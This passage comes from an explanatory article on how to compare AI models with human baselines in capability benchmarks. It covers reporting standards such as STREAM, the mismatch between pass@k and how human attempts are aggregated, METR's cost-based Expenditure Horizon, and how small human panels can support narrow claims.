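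| Conditions | Time allowed and resources | Incentives, time spent and any problems during the test |

For full credit, *STREAM (ChemBio)* also requires a short justification if the human statistic is neither the mean nor the same measure as the model's. An any-of-five human score next to a model's pass@1 would need this justification. A developer who reported a human mean next to a model's pass@10 would have to justify using pass@10, but not pairing it with the human mean. A footnote partly covers this gap, since it says to use the same metrics on both sides wherever possible. A stricter rule would require a justification whenever the two sides use different measures or different values of k.

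In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. All three reports came out before STREAM. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report for at least one test, and eight of those were met in full. No report met the other seven.

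All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work. OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human score but no confidence interval for the model, while Google DeepMind gave the interval but no human score. A reader of any one report therefore couldn't judge whether the difference between the model and the experts could be due to chance.

Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the experts on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This human baseline is more informative than Google DeepMind's own comparison with earlier Gemini models, but the virology scores were measured differently. The experts had to find every correct option for each question, while the model had to choose only one. Reed and colleagues point out this difference, which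 favours the model.

The answer format can also hide differences between models. On the virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one option. When they had to find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Newer guidance from NAAIMES deals with aggregation more directly, at least for AI. It warns that the choice between pass@k, a majority vote and the mean across trials "affects what is being measured", and asks evaluators to document that choice. It says human baselines "should themselves be statistically robust", but leaves open how to combine people's attempts. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A comparison that uses different aggregation rules for AI and humans could still be reproducible, so checking reproducibility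 alone won't reveal the mismatch.

The US standards agency NIST issued a draft guide to automated tests of language models in January 2026. The guide covers choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes another NIST draft, with a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. NIST's guidelines are voluntary.

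### Equal attempts or equal cost

Giving people and AI the same number of attempts can seem arbitrary when one attempt costs far more than the other. Suppose that in the invented example, a person's attempt costs $50 and a model run costs $1. Someone choosing between hiring a person and using the model then has good reason to compare one human attempt with 50 model runs, which cost the same in total.

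In a review of ways to measure AI ability, METR (2026) describes cost-of-pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. On item 4, it is $250 for people ($50/0.2) and $1.25 for the model ($1/0.8). On items 5 and 6, it is again $250 for people, but it cannot be calculated for the model, which never succeeded.

Five failed runs are weak evidence about whether any of 50 runs would succeed. If the model had a 2% chance of success on each run, it would fail five times in a row about 90% of the time, but at least one of 50 runs would succeed about 64% of the time. If it had no chance, all 50 would fail. A developer who wants to claim a result at equal cost has to pay for all the runs rather than extrapolate from a few.

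METR argues that the total should include all costs. If checking an answer takes $2 of someone's time, a $1 run costs $3, and $50 buys 16 checked runs. Checking may cost almost nothing for a proof that a computer can verify, but checking a medical diagnosis may cost more than asking a doctor in the first place.

Money has advantages over time as a common unit. It covers wages, computing and experiments, and a laboratory choosing between hiring people and running AI needs to know how much progress each would make for the same money. METR's *Expenditure Horizon* reduces the comparison to one number, the budget at which people and AI make equal progress. This is the largest x for which s_A(x) is at least s_H(x), where s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the AI and human scores after spending x dollars. Below the horizon the AI system is usually the better buy, and above it people are.

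On the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes about $2,500 of human labour. The horizons of the AI models it tested ranged from $0 to about $3,000. The human figure is very uncertain, since it relies on interviews with two contributors and on a language model's guesses about how long other contributions took. The agents spent most of their money on experiments, and METR thinks a better set-up could have been much cheaper.

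A horizon exists only if people eventually overtake the AI system. If the AI system is ahead at every budget, METR suggests comparing how much each side spends to reach the same score. This works even when the AI system is far ahead, as long as people can reach that score.

Researchers disagree about how much the choice between equal attempts and equal cost matters in practice. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that AI agents mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all. If so, extra runs up to the human price would seldom change who wins. Jaffe and Sherburn, whose experts cost about 30 times as much per attempt as Claude Opus 5.5, think that spending as much on the model as on the experts could improve its results substantially. The answer probably varies by task, and plotting score against spending would settle it for any particular test.

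An equal-cost comparison also depends on arbitrary factors. Wages differ between countries, AI prices change within months, and a discount for large customers could change which side wins. A report should give the prices, the date and the number of attempts so readers can redo the calculation. Both sides should also know their budget in advance, because someone with a week plans differently from someone with a day.

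Comparing people and models at the same number of attempts is still useful for claims about ability. If five people can solve an item that a model fails in five runs, that suggests a difference in what they know or can work out, whatever the price. Comparing them at the same total cost is better for claims about replacing people or saving money. Plotting each side's score against the number of attempts, k, and giving the price per attempt supports both kinds of claim.

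### Small budgets and short headlines

Good panels are expensive, but a small one can support a narrow claim. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web search on Korean topics, used four native speakers for its human baseline. Each of the 60 items went to one speaker, who had a single attempt of up to 30 minutes, so the study needed at most 30 hours of searching. The speakers ran out of time without an answer on 44 items, so they solved at most 16, or 27%. The paper states that the result doesn't measure what people could do with unlimited time, specialised tools or collaboration.

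This design gives an individual mean, but no any-of-k score or vote, because nobody shared an item. With the same 60 attempts, three people could each have tried 20 items. If m people try each of I items, the average solve rate is p, and two people's results on an item have correlation r, the variance of the human score is

p(1 − p)(1 + (m − 1)r)/(Im)

Ignoring differences in overall skill, for a solve rate of 50% and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is 6.5 points with one person on each of 60 items and 7.6 points with three people on each of 20. The extra point of uncertainty is worth accepting to learn how votes and groups of up to three would score. The larger drawback is that 20 items cover less of the subject.

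If developers cannot assemble even a small panel, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks them to explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as a threshold set by experts or a stronger model's score. It warns that comparisons with other models can hide a worrying level of ability, because those models keep improving too. A developer without a human baseline can publish one of these comparisons, but has no basis for calling its model "human level".

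Journalists, buyers and leaderboard maintainers will still want one number. The developer can give them the comparison it chose in advance, usually the individual mean against pass@1, and state the aggregation rule in the label. "Model 63%, person 50%, one attempt each" is short enough for a headline. It leaves out the uncertainty and the reversal at k = 2, which belong in the first paragraph below it. Leaderboard maintainers can likewise rename the "human" row "average person" or "any of five people".
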